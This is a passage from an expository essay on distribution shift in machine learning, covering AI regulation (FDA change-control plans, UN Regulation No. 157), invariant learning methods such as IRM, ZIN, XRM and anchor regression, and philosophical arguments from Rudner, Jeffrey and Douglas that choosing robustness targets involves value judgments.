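Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had already complained about a lack of openness to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption*, only participants receive the minutes and attendance lists of the AI standards committee. In a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) recognized that the Commission had taken concrete steps and found no maladministration. Two days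 later, the Ombudsman announced a request for more transparency in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Patients who want a say in which tests a detector must pass will struggle to influence the committee because they cannot read its minutes.

### Medical devices and automated vehicles

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device also proposes its *intended use*, including the disease and patients the device is for. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer usually has to show that its device is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The FDA can ask for more evidence, for instance from other hospitals, or refuse clearance.

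Since December 2022, American law has also allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what benefits and risks it foresees. For example, it could plan to retrain a detector for a new scanner and state how accurate the new version must be. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. The manufacturer must therefore consider some future shifts, but only those it chooses to include. The plan also covers only changes to the device, not changes at the hospital that uses it.

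Rules for automated vehicles use a similar idea, the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which the EU and Japan apply, covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's attention. It limits these systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original 2020 version set a maximum speed of 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h. Within these limits, the manufacturer declares the exact conditions, and a national authority must approve the vehicle.

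The regulation even includes a specific shift and a pass mark. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead of the automated one. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a crash whenever the time left before impact is greater than

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

Here v is the difference in speed between the two cars. The first term is the time needed if the automated car brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay. At a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds.

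The car must also detect when it is about to leave its declared conditions and signal the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must stop. An X-ray model without such a check would diagnose an image from an unfamiliar scanner as it would any other.

| Rules | Who names the conditions | Who approves them | What the provider still decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The provider, though the law adds foreseeable misuse | The provider itself for most listed uses, and often an outside body for regulated products | The test data, measures and pass marks |
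| FDA | The manufacturer | The FDA, before sale | Which patients to include and which later changes to plan for |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Governments set the outer limits, and the manufacturer declares conditions within them | A national authority | Any narrower limits, and how to meet the requirements |

None of these regimes gives patients or road users the right to add a test for a particular product. The vehicle regulation comes closest to the view that public authorities should decide, because governments agreed on both the shift and the pass mark. They could do this partly because anyone can calculate how quickly a car can brake and partly because they kept these cars away from pedestrians and cyclists. An authority writing a similar rule for the pneumonia detector would have no formula for how much one hospital's patients may differ from another's.

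## Can data alone show which features to ignore?

Many datasets don't record which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that software cannot recover the environments from the examples and their labels without further information or assumptions. If it could, nobody would have to decide how to divide the data.

### Two explanations for the same data

Their proof starts from an example that reduces Colored MNIST, the dataset of red and green digits, to three yes-or-no variables: shape, color and label. In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and color 85%:

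| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
| --- | --- |
| Shape and color | 63.75% |
| Color only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

At least two processes could have produced this table. In the first, shape determines the label, and the two match 75% of the time in both environments. Color then depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, color determines the label, and the two match 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

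If each environment supplies half the examples, the varying rates average 85% for color and 75% for shape. Both features then match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of examples under either process, and the other three rows are also the same under both. A method that receives only the pooled examples therefore cannot tell which process produced them. More examples would only make the estimates of these four percentages more precise.

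However, the right model depends on whether shape or color determines the label. A model that relies on the other feature could be right only 10% of the time in a new environment. Someone who knows which environment each example came from can see which rate stays fixed.

Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images. They built MCOLOR, a reversed version of Colored MNIST in which color's relation to the label is fixed and shape's relation varies. In each dataset's test environment, the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

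| Method | Knows the environments | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average-loss training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failure trains a model to focus on examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Invariant risk minimization was the only method that did well on both datasets, and it was also the only one given the environments.

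The result for EIIL is the most revealing, because that method tries to work out the environments for itself. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, designed it in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by minimizing its average loss.
2. Divide the examples into two groups so that the same prediction by the reference model means something as different as possible in each.
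3. Treat the groups as environments and run an invariant method on them.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on color. The best division puts examples whose color matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Color is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both, so the invariant method keeps shape. On MCOLOR, the reference model also relies on color, so the same procedure discards color, which it should have kept. Dividing the examples by whether their shape matches the label would have led the method to keep color instead, because color would then be right 85% of the time in both groups.

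Creager and colleagues had already identified this dependence. They varied the share of labels flipped at random in Colored MNIST. With the usual 25% flipped, their method, EIIL, scored 68.4% on the test, slightly above the 65.5% for invariant risk minimization with the original environments. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than color did, so the reference model learned shape. In that case, average-loss training did well and EIIL failed.

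### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues extend the example to a theorem. They define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label, and assume that a causal model generates the data and that different features always produce different inputs. The learner sees only inputs and labels pooled from several environments. They prove that if the data contain spurious features, another causal process produces exactly the same pooled distribution, but with at least one of those features as an invariant feature.

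The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be broken up in any order. Let v be the invariant feature, s the spurious one and y the label. Then

$$P(v)\,P(y \mid v)\,P(s \mid y, v) = P(s)\,P(y \mid s)\,P(v \mid y, s)$$

The left side describes the original process, which draws v, then a label that depends on v, then s. The right side describes a process that starts with s and draws the label from it. Both give the same data, but in the second, s causes the label and v does not. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them for s.

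The theorem does not show that the two processes are equally plausible. For the pneumonia detector, the alternative might be a process in which the metal token on the patient's chest causes pneumonia. Any doctor would reject that, but would be using medical knowledge that the pooled images and labels do not contain.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reports the same difficulty for network data, such as molecules. In its example, the invariant part of a network disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the two environments are pooled, both parts disagree 20% of the time. In the paper's tests, two methods designed to infer the environments did worse than average-loss training. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a related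 problem in choosing which unlabeled examples people should label, because the inputs alone do not distinguish invariant from spurious features.

### Assumptions that replace the missing environments

Software that infers environments can still work well if its assumptions suit the data. The best results come from *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023). XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently predicts a different label for an example it was not trained on, XRM often replaces the label with that prediction. This makes both networks rely more and more on whatever pattern they learned first. After training, the examples that either network gets wrong form one environment, and the rest form the other.

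Pezeshki and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, measuring each model's accuracy on the group it served worst. They combined it with a training method that minimizes the worst group's error. Averaged across the datasets, this accuracy was 61.6% without groups, 70.1% with human-labeled groups, and 78.1% with inferred groups. The lead over human labels comes from one dataset, a version of Colored MNIST, where inferred groups gave 69.7% and human-labeled groups gave 10.1%. On the other six, the two averaged nearly the same, with 79.5% for inferred groups and 80.1% for human-labeled ones.

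This is strong evidence that developers can often do without environment labels. But the method assumes that networks learn spurious patterns more easily and quickly than invariant ones. Waterbirds, one of the seven datasets, consists of bird photos pasted onto pictures of land or water. The assumption is reasonable there, because a lake is easier to recognize than the shape of a beak. It fails for MCOLOR, where the easier pattern is the one to keep. The seven datasets cannot show how often the assumption holds elsewhere, because people had already decided which groups should count in the scores.

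### Time and place as clues

Lin and colleagues propose using information that often comes with the data, such as when or where someone took a photo. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples using only this extra information, which they call Z. It looks for the division that makes the model's features appear least stable, while training the model to use features that stay stable under every such division.

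They prove, under some technical assumptions, that ZIN finds the invariant features if two conditions hold, and can fail if either does not:

- For someone who already knows the invariant features, Z adds nothing about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the label.

For example, the date of an X-ray would break the first condition if pneumonia is more common in winter, because the same shadow would then mean a higher chance of disease in January than in July. The label itself also cannot serve as Z, and neither can a free choice of group for each example, which EIIL uses.

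Lin and colleagues trained models to predict house prices, adjusted for the year of construction, using houses built between 1900 and 1950. They then tested the models on houses built over the next 50 years, with the construction year as Z. ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for average-loss training and 0.45 for invariant risk minimization with environments of ten years each. They also trained models to classify types of land from satellite data and tested them in Africa, which was absent from the training data. ZIN was right 66.1% of the time using location and 62.5% using climate, compared with 58.3% for average-loss training. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result for climate to a violation of the first condition, since climate itself helps to predict the type of land.

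The quality of Z also matters. When the task was to recognize smiles in photos where smiling was linked to gender, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% when Z contained one extra attribute, such as whether the person looked young, and 67.3% when it contained seven. Invariant risk minimization reached 75.0%, but it received environments based on gender.

ZIN therefore needs less information than a full list of environments, but someone still has to know enough about causes to choose Z. Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to remove this step too. They prove that software can divide the data using attributes that are independent of the label, provided the data meet certain conditions. Their result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because these conditions rule out some of the processes the theorem allows.

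### Too few environments

Knowing the environments is not always enough to tell which features to ignore. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows this with a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others vary between environments. In an invented example, three hospitals measure the lungs, brightness and contrast in each X-ray. The table gives the average measurements for patients with pneumonia. The averages for healthy patients are the same with the opposite sign.

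| Measurement | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Contrast | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Brightness plus contrast | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia, and the three measurements vary independently around their averages with variance 1. A developer has data only from hospitals 1 and 2. Brightness and contrast are each related to pneumonia differently at the two hospitals, but their sum has the same relationship to it at both. A rule that uses the lung measurement and this sum therefore looks invariant. It misdiagnoses 1% of patients, compared with 16% for a rule that uses the lung measurement alone, so invariant risk minimization selects it. At hospital 3, it misdiagnoses 93% of patients, while the lung rule still misdiagnoses 16%.

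If the developer also had data from hospital 3, no combination of brightness and contrast would look invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models, even with unlimited data from every environment. Apart from unusual coincidences, invariant risk minimization finds the right model only if there are more environments than features that vary between them. Colored MNIST has one such feature, color, which fits the finding that two environments were enough, but an X-ray may have a great many.

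"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a non-linear model that behaves like the correct invariant model on almost all the training data, but like a model trained to minimize average loss in sufficiently different environments. Its penalty is so small that telling it apart from the correct model could take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of varying features. This shows that the objective permits a bad solution, though not that training would usually find it.

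### A penalty that misses differences

The practical version of invariant risk minimization, IRMv1, has another weakness. Its penalty checks only whether multiplying all of a model's predictions by the same number would reduce the error in any environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show what this can miss. In their example, labels are +1 or −1. Shape matches the label 90% of the time everywhere, and color matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. With a very large weight on the penalty, IRMv1 makes these predictions:

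| Features | Average label, environment 1 | Average label, environment 2 | IRMv1's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape +1, color +1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Shape +1, color −1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The prediction in the top row is slightly too high in both environments, and the one in the bottom row is too low. Making all the predictions larger would improve the bottom row and worsen the top one. The two effects cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero even though the average labels differ between environments. The full objective rules out this solution and selects a predictor that ignores color and predicts 0.8 whenever the shape is +1.

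In a new environment where color matches the label only 10% of the time, IRMv1 has an error (half the mean squared error) of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the full objective and 0.28 for average-loss training. Adding training environments does not help if color mismatches the label less than 28% of the time in all of them. The practical damage may be smaller, because all three models give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on such images, IRMv1 did about as well as average-loss training.

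An invariance found in training may not extend to unobserved environments, even if the data change continuously from one environment to the next, because the pattern of change can be different outside the observed range. But if the probabilities follow a smooth mathematical formula (an analytic function) and the features and labels have finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for an invariance found with the full objective to extend to the others.

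### How different the environments must be

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies how much the environments need to differ, using a number γ that is larger when spurious features vary more between environments. In one linear setting, no amount of data can identify the invariant features if the spurious ones relate to the label in the same way in every environment. Otherwise, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required.

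In the paper's simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly identified features from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many examples, with other conditions fixed, increased it from 70% to 100%. A hospital group collecting more X-rays may therefore learn more from one unusual hospital than from several similar ones. But large differences in one feature are not enough to identify the others. The paper's general condition for identifying all the spurious features requires at least one more environment than the number of independent ways those features can vary, the same minimum that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

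Even when the data contain the answer, finding it may take too long. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that deciding whether two environments share any useful invariant linear rule is NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of features unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The 2026 paper reaches a similar conclusion about finding the invariant features, assuming a related search problem is hard. In its simulations, trying every combination needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

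These results concern the hardest cases. Fast methods can succeed if, for example, only a few features are invariant, or if invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment. A developer who relies on such a method is again assuming something about the data.

### What kind of information is missing

The theorem of Lin and colleagues shows that a developer needs something beyond the pooled data, but not that this must be a value judgment. The argument that a value judgment is unavoidable because stability reduces accuracy depends on premises that the theorem does not contain.

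In the example with shape and color, the two processes differ in how the labels arose, which is a question of fact. Anyone who watched the researchers build the datasets, or who has a record of which examples came from which environment, would know the answer. An experiment could also settle it, because changing a digit's color before it is labeled would change how often each label occurs only if color determines the label. A developer with none of this evidence has to guess, but whether the guess is right doesn't depend on the developer's values.

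## What stability costs and why the choice involves values

A developer who knows for certain that color is the unstable feature still has to decide whether to give it up. Suppose a rule that reads the shape of a digit is right 75% of the time everywhere. A rule that reads its color is right 85% of the time in normal environments, but only 10% of the time where the link between color and label reverses. If the chance of meeting a reversed environment is p, the color rule's expected accuracy is

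$$0.85(1-p) + 0.10p = 0.85 - 0.75p$$

The color rule's expected accuracy is below the shape rule's 75% only if p, the probability of a reversal, is more than 2/15, or about 13%. If p is 5%, a developer who ignores color gives up about six percentage points of expected accuracy. But the shape rule has the better worst case, 75% against the color rule's 10%, however unlikely the reversal is.

### The trade-off in a simulation and in real data

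Subbaswamy and colleagues study this trade-off in their 2019 hierarchy paper and prove that, in the linear case, a stable model has the same error in every environment in the shift set. A model that also uses the unstable relation does better only in and near its training environment, as ordinary regression did in the aspirin simulation.

In their simulation, one relation varies in strength between environments. They drew 1,000 strengths from a bell curve centered on the training value, then repeated this with increasingly wide curves. For each model they calculated the average *regret*, which is how much its error exceeds that of the best possible model for the same environment. The unstable model had lower average regret than the stable one when the curve's standard deviation was below 3.1, but its worst-case error was higher for every curve. The researchers also tried a compromise that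 started from the stable model and added unstable features back as long as this lowered the expected error. For standard deviations below 3.3, its worst case was as bad as the unstable model's.

They then used 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle-rental scheme, with the four seasons as environments. One model predicted rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The stable model used only humidity and wind speed. They trained both models on each season in turn and tested them on the other three. The errors reported are mean squared errors in the square root of the number of rentals.

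| | All features | Stable features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error in the training season | 37 | 41 |
| Average error in new seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of errors in new seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was less accurate on average, even in new seasons, although the researchers had used data from all four seasons to choose its features. But its errors fell within a much narrower range. A bicycle rental company might prefer the model with all the features, because a bad season would only leave some bicycles in the wrong places. A hospital that predicts deaths might accept a higher average error to avoid a season in which its model fails.

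Sometimes there is no trade-off. In the 16 tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied, the models that used every feature did best in both the training environments and the new one.

### Anchor regression and the size of the shift

A developer can also choose a model between these two extremes. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method with a setting, γ, for how large a shift to guard against. It needs an *anchor*, a variable such as the location or the experimental batch, which influences the other variables but which none of them influences. The method splits a linear model's errors into the part that the anchor predicts and the rest, and then solves

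$$\min_b\ E\big[(\text{rest})^2\big] + \gamma\,E\big[(\text{part predicted by the anchor})^2\big]$$

Here b stands for the model's coefficients and E for the average over the training data. At γ = 1 the two parts have equal weight, which gives ordinary least-squares regression. A larger γ penalizes errors that differ systematically between locations or batches. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear causal models, this sum equals the worst-case error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, where γ limits the size of the shifts.

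One of their examples can be read as a problem about genes. X is the activity of one gene, Y that of another, and H that of a third gene that nobody measured. The anchor A is the experimental batch, coded as 1 or −1. The equations are

$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$$

H and both noise terms have variance 1. In a new laboratory, something shifts X by a fixed amount instead of by A. The equations give these mean squared errors for predicting Y from X:

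| Setting | Coefficient of X | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| γ = ∞ (causal effect) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Least squares uses X partly as a proxy for H, which improves its predictions until something other than H moves X. The causal coefficient doesn't use X this way, and its error is the same for every shift. The model with γ = 5 has the lowest possible worst-case error for shifts of up to √5 (about 2.2), and it has a lower error than the causal model for shifts of up to about 3.5.

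For normally distributed data, choosing γ also means choosing the percentage of environments in which to limit the error. If there is one anchor and future environments vary as the training ones did, γ = 3.84 minimizes the error level that 95% of environments stay below, and γ = 6.63 does the same for 99%. The training data can show the trade-off at each setting, but somebody has to decide whether failure in one environment out of 20 is acceptable.

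The choice of anchor matters as much as γ. A model meant to work in new locations needs an anchor that records location, and an anchor that records the batch may not help. In another of the paper's examples, the shift acted on the hidden variable H instead of on X. The causal coefficient, which protects against shifts of any size in X, did worse there than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5, whatever the size of the shift.

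### Group-based worst-case training

*Group-based worst-case training* takes a list of groups that someone has drawn up in advance and minimizes the model's error on the group where it is highest. This amounts to robust training with the list of groups as the shift set. An algorithm can minimize the worst group's error by repeatedly giving more weight to the groups with the highest error. The method also guards against changes in the groups' proportions, because a model that is wrong about at most 10% of each group is wrong about at most 10% of any mixture of them.

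Which rule the method selects depends on how patients are grouped. In the example of the invented hospitals A, B and C, if each hospital is a group, the method selects the rule that requires both a shadow and a token on the left. That rule's highest error is 5%, at C, while the shadow rule has an error of 15% at B. But the rule that requires both clues misses half of C's pneumonia patients. If C's pneumonia patients count as a separate group, its highest error becomes 50%, and the method selects the shadow rule instead.

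This change spares half of C's pneumonia patients a missed diagnosis, but it raises the error rate at B from 4% to 15%. All of the shadow rule's errors at B are false diagnoses of pneumonia in healthy people. People who agree on these figures can still disagree about which rule to use, because the answer depends on how bad a missed pneumonia is compared with an unnecessary treatment.

### The argument from inductive risk

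Philosophers of science had a general version of this argument long before machine learning was common. It concerns *inductive risk*, a term that Carl Hempel introduced in 1965 for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
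2. No evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

People would demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner avoids arguing from scientists' biases or choice of topics. He thinks those arguments are weak, because an opponent can reply that choosing a topic comes before the scientific work and that bias distorts it.

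The argument also applies to shift sets. A developer who leaves a shift out accepts the hypothesis that it will not happen or will do little harm, which the training data cannot prove. The model may fail in use if that hypothesis is wrong, but including a shift that never happens may give users a less accurate model without any benefit. Where there is a trade-off, reducing one of these risks increases the other, so the developer has to judge how bad each mistake would be.

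The color example shows how much this judgment can matter. Suppose a mistake in a reversed environment is k times as bad as one in a normal environment, perhaps because nobody there checks the model's answers. The color rule then does more expected harm than the shape rule if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{2}{13k}$$

With k = 1, this gives the earlier threshold of 2/15. With k = 10, the threshold falls to 1/66, or about 1.5%. Two developers who agree that a reversal has a 5% chance should therefore choose different rules if one thinks k is 1 and the other thinks it is 10.

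In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas extends the argument from accepting hypotheses to choosing methods, classifying data and interpreting results. One of her examples is the statistical standard in animal tests of whether dioxins cause cancer. For a given experiment, a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Scientists can reduce both kinds of error only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals. A developer can similarly reduce both risks by collecting data from more varied environments, but at some point has to stop collecting and choose.

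Douglas also holds that values can help people decide how much evidence is enough, but cannot serve as evidence. A developer who fears missed diagnoses may therefore demand stronger proof that a relation is stable, but that fear is not a reason to think the relation is unstable.

### Could experts just report the probabilities?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concludes that scientists should not accept hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and let other people act on those probabilities.

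He gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A physician wants to give it to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. A given probability that the vaccine is safe could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for anyone with less at stake.

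A developer could follow this advice by offering both the shape rule and the color rule, and reporting their accuracy in each environment and the 5% chance of a reversal. A customer who thinks k is 1 would take the color rule, and one who thinks it is 10 would take the shape rule. Because customers can differ in this way, developers have a good reason not to make the choice alone. But offering both rules only moves the value judgment to the customer, and a hospital's value for k may differ from its patients'.

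Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and so has already judged the evidence to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection among the most serious to his view and conceded that such difficulties may be fatal to it.

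There may be no probability to report for a distribution shift. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out that people often lack the information to assign probabilities to the distributions a model will encounter in use, and that for some choices such probabilities make no sense. A hospital can estimate how often its scanners break down, but it has little basis for estimating the chance that a future admission policy will reverse the link between asthma and survival.

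A developer who doesn't know the probabilities could choose the model with the best worst case. Jeffrey calls this rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because whoever follows it acts as if the least favorable probabilities were the true ones. In the color example, that means acting as if the chance of a reversal were at least 2/15. He accepts that such caution is sometimes right but says there is no account of when. Not knowing the probabilities therefore doesn't determine how cautious a developer should be.

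Douglas answers Jeffrey differently, arguing that scientists take many risks before anyone else sees a result. For example, labeling merely possible cases as pneumonia, as Mount Sinai did, misses fewer sick people but mislabels more healthy ones. Every accuracy figure the developer later reports depends on that decision, and a hospital that receives only the figures cannot reverse it.

A developer could publish the labeling rule and repeat the analysis with another one, but could not do this for every such decision because there are too many. Jeffrey's division of labor is therefore realistic for a few large choices, such as whether to guard against new scanners, but not for every step. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but reaches a similar conclusion to his about scientists who advise policy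 makers.

### When the developer knows where the model will be used

Another objection is that a developer who knows where a model will be used needs only a forecast. If a hospital will use a detector on its own patients for one year, the right model is the one that will work best on those patients. To choose it, the developer has to predict how much next year's images will differ from this year's, which is a question of fact.

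Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, provide some support for this view. They study software that helps governments decide where in a country to settle asylum seekers by predicting how well each family would do in each place. Local conditions change through many small, unpredictable events, and no opponent is trying to make the model fail. Worst-case methods can be too cautious for such changes, and methods that look for invariant relations may find none.

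A government knows the long-term outcomes only of people who arrived some time ago. Bansak and colleagues use data on these people to learn how long-term outcomes depend on background and early outcomes. They use this relation to estimate long-term outcomes for more recent arrivals, whose early outcomes are already known, and then train a model to predict those estimates from background alone. On data about asylum seekers in the Netherlands and an early-education program in the United States, this method had substantially lower error than using only the old long-term outcomes or only the recent early ones.

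Their theory assumes that the random changes have no overall direction and rarely alter the probability of an outcome by much. If this is true, a developer can improve the model without deciding which relations must stay fixed. But the theory does not cover a sudden reversal, such as a hospital sending asthmatic patients home after years of admitting them to intensive care. Anyone who uses the method has to accept that no such change will happen, which raises Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough to accept a claim.

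The objection succeeds completely only when the developer is certain. If the link between color and label will definitely not reverse, the color rule is better for every value of k. If there is a 5% chance that it will, even a perfect forecast of that chance does not determine the value of k. Using ordinary average error does not avoid the question, because it treats errors of the same size as equally bad, whoever suffers them.

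### Which parts are matters of fact

Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness helps separate facts from values. They argue that calling a model robust requires specifying what should stay stable, what may change, how far it may change and how much variation is tolerable. A hospital might require that a pneumonia detector's accuracy fall by no more than three percentage points when the detector moves to any of five listed scanners. Whether a model meets this requirement is a matter of fact, which the hospital can test if it has images from all five.

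Setting the stability requirement involves values as well as facts. Freiesleben and Grote let the user choose the range of changes and say that a universal range makes little sense, since every model fails under some distribution. Facts about which scanners hospitals are likely to buy should influence that choice. But whether to include a scanner that only one small clinic uses also depends on how much errors on its patients matter compared with a small loss of accuracy for everyone else. The amount of variation to tolerate depends on the stakes too. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less in a model that supports medical decisions than in one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

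In the color example, the accuracy figures and p are matters of fact, even if nobody can estimate p well. The value of k is partly factual, because researchers can find out what happens to people after a wrong answer, but comparing those harms requires a value judgment, especially when they fall on different people. Data from more environments may settle a disagreement about p, but it won't settle one about k between developers who already agree on all the facts. They need some other way to decide whose judgment counts.

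## Which features count as legitimate

People may not want a model to use a relation even if it is stable. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men, but people may object if an image generator draws every nurse as a woman and every executive as a man. A *legitimate feature* is one that a model may rely on under some stated standard, but researchers often call a feature spurious without making their standard clear.

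Bell and Wang collected 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded the reasons given in each for objecting to them. Many papers gave more than one. The table lists the five standards and shows whether the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia meets each one.

| Standard | Share of papers | Is asthma a legitimate sign of lower risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The relation generalizes to new data | 44% | Only where hospitals send asthmatic patients to intensive care |
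| The feature is relevant to the task | 36% | Yes, because asthma affects the lungs |
| Using it does no harm | 28% | Yes for an insurer's forecast, no for deciding whom to admit |
| A human would use it in the same way | 18% | No, because a doctor would treat asthma as a danger |
| The relation is causal | 4% | Yes, because asthma leads to intensive care, which saves lives |

Most of these standards need further choices before anyone can apply them. Bell and Wang describe a photo from a widely used image collection that shows an angler holding a tench, a kind of fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the collection has a label for tench but none for anglers. Similarly, requiring a model to reason like a doctor would rule out one that finds signs of disease doctors overlook.

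Causation is a more clearly defined criterion, but it excludes some useful features. The brightness of the night and the range of the tides both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the link spurious, but someone could predict one from the other for as long as the moon stays in orbit.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a model to ignore something. Let Z be an attribute that someone has decided should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A rule f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, for all values z and z′,

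$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

For example, a shop might want to predict whether readers will find a review helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should then leave the prediction unchanged.

Nobody can observe the review that the same customer would have written in a different mood, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that developers can check in ordinary data. An invariant rule can use only W, the part of the input that Z (here, the customer's mood) does not influence. The condition depends on how W is related to Z, which depends on whether the features cause the label Y or the label causes the features.

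Suppose the features cause the label, as when readers vote on a review after reading it. The type of product, U, may influence both sentiment and votes, for instance if book reviews are more positive and book buyers vote more often. Two paths connect W to Z, where V is the part of the text that sentiment influences and that also affects the votes:

$$W \to Y \leftarrow U \to Z \qquad\qquad W \to Y \leftarrow V \leftarrow Z$$

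On both paths, two arrows meet at Y, so Y blocks the link as long as nobody holds Y fixed. W is therefore independent of Z, and so is every prediction based on W alone:

$$f(X) \perp Z$$

The predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. Fairness researchers call this condition *demographic parity* when Z is an attribute such as race.

Now suppose the label causes the features, as when a reviewer decides how many stars a film deserves and then writes a text to match. Z is the genre, and U is the audience, since fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror. The paths are now

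$$W \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \to Z \qquad\qquad W \leftarrow Y \to V \leftarrow Z$$

The path through V is blocked, because two arrows meet there. The path through U is active, so W and Z are associated, but holding Y fixed blocks it. This gives a different condition, known as *equalized odds*:

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

Among films with the same rating, the predictions must have the same distribution in every genre. This condition also applies when the features cause the rating, provided that genre and rating are linked only through how the data was selected.

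Using the wrong condition can lead a developer to reject a good rule. Suppose 70% of romances and 30% of horror films get good ratings, and "wonderful" appears in 90% of good reviews and 10% of bad ones in both genres. A rule that uses only this word predicts a good rating for 66% of romances and 34% of horror films. The rule fails demographic parity because these rates differ, even though it doesn't use genre.

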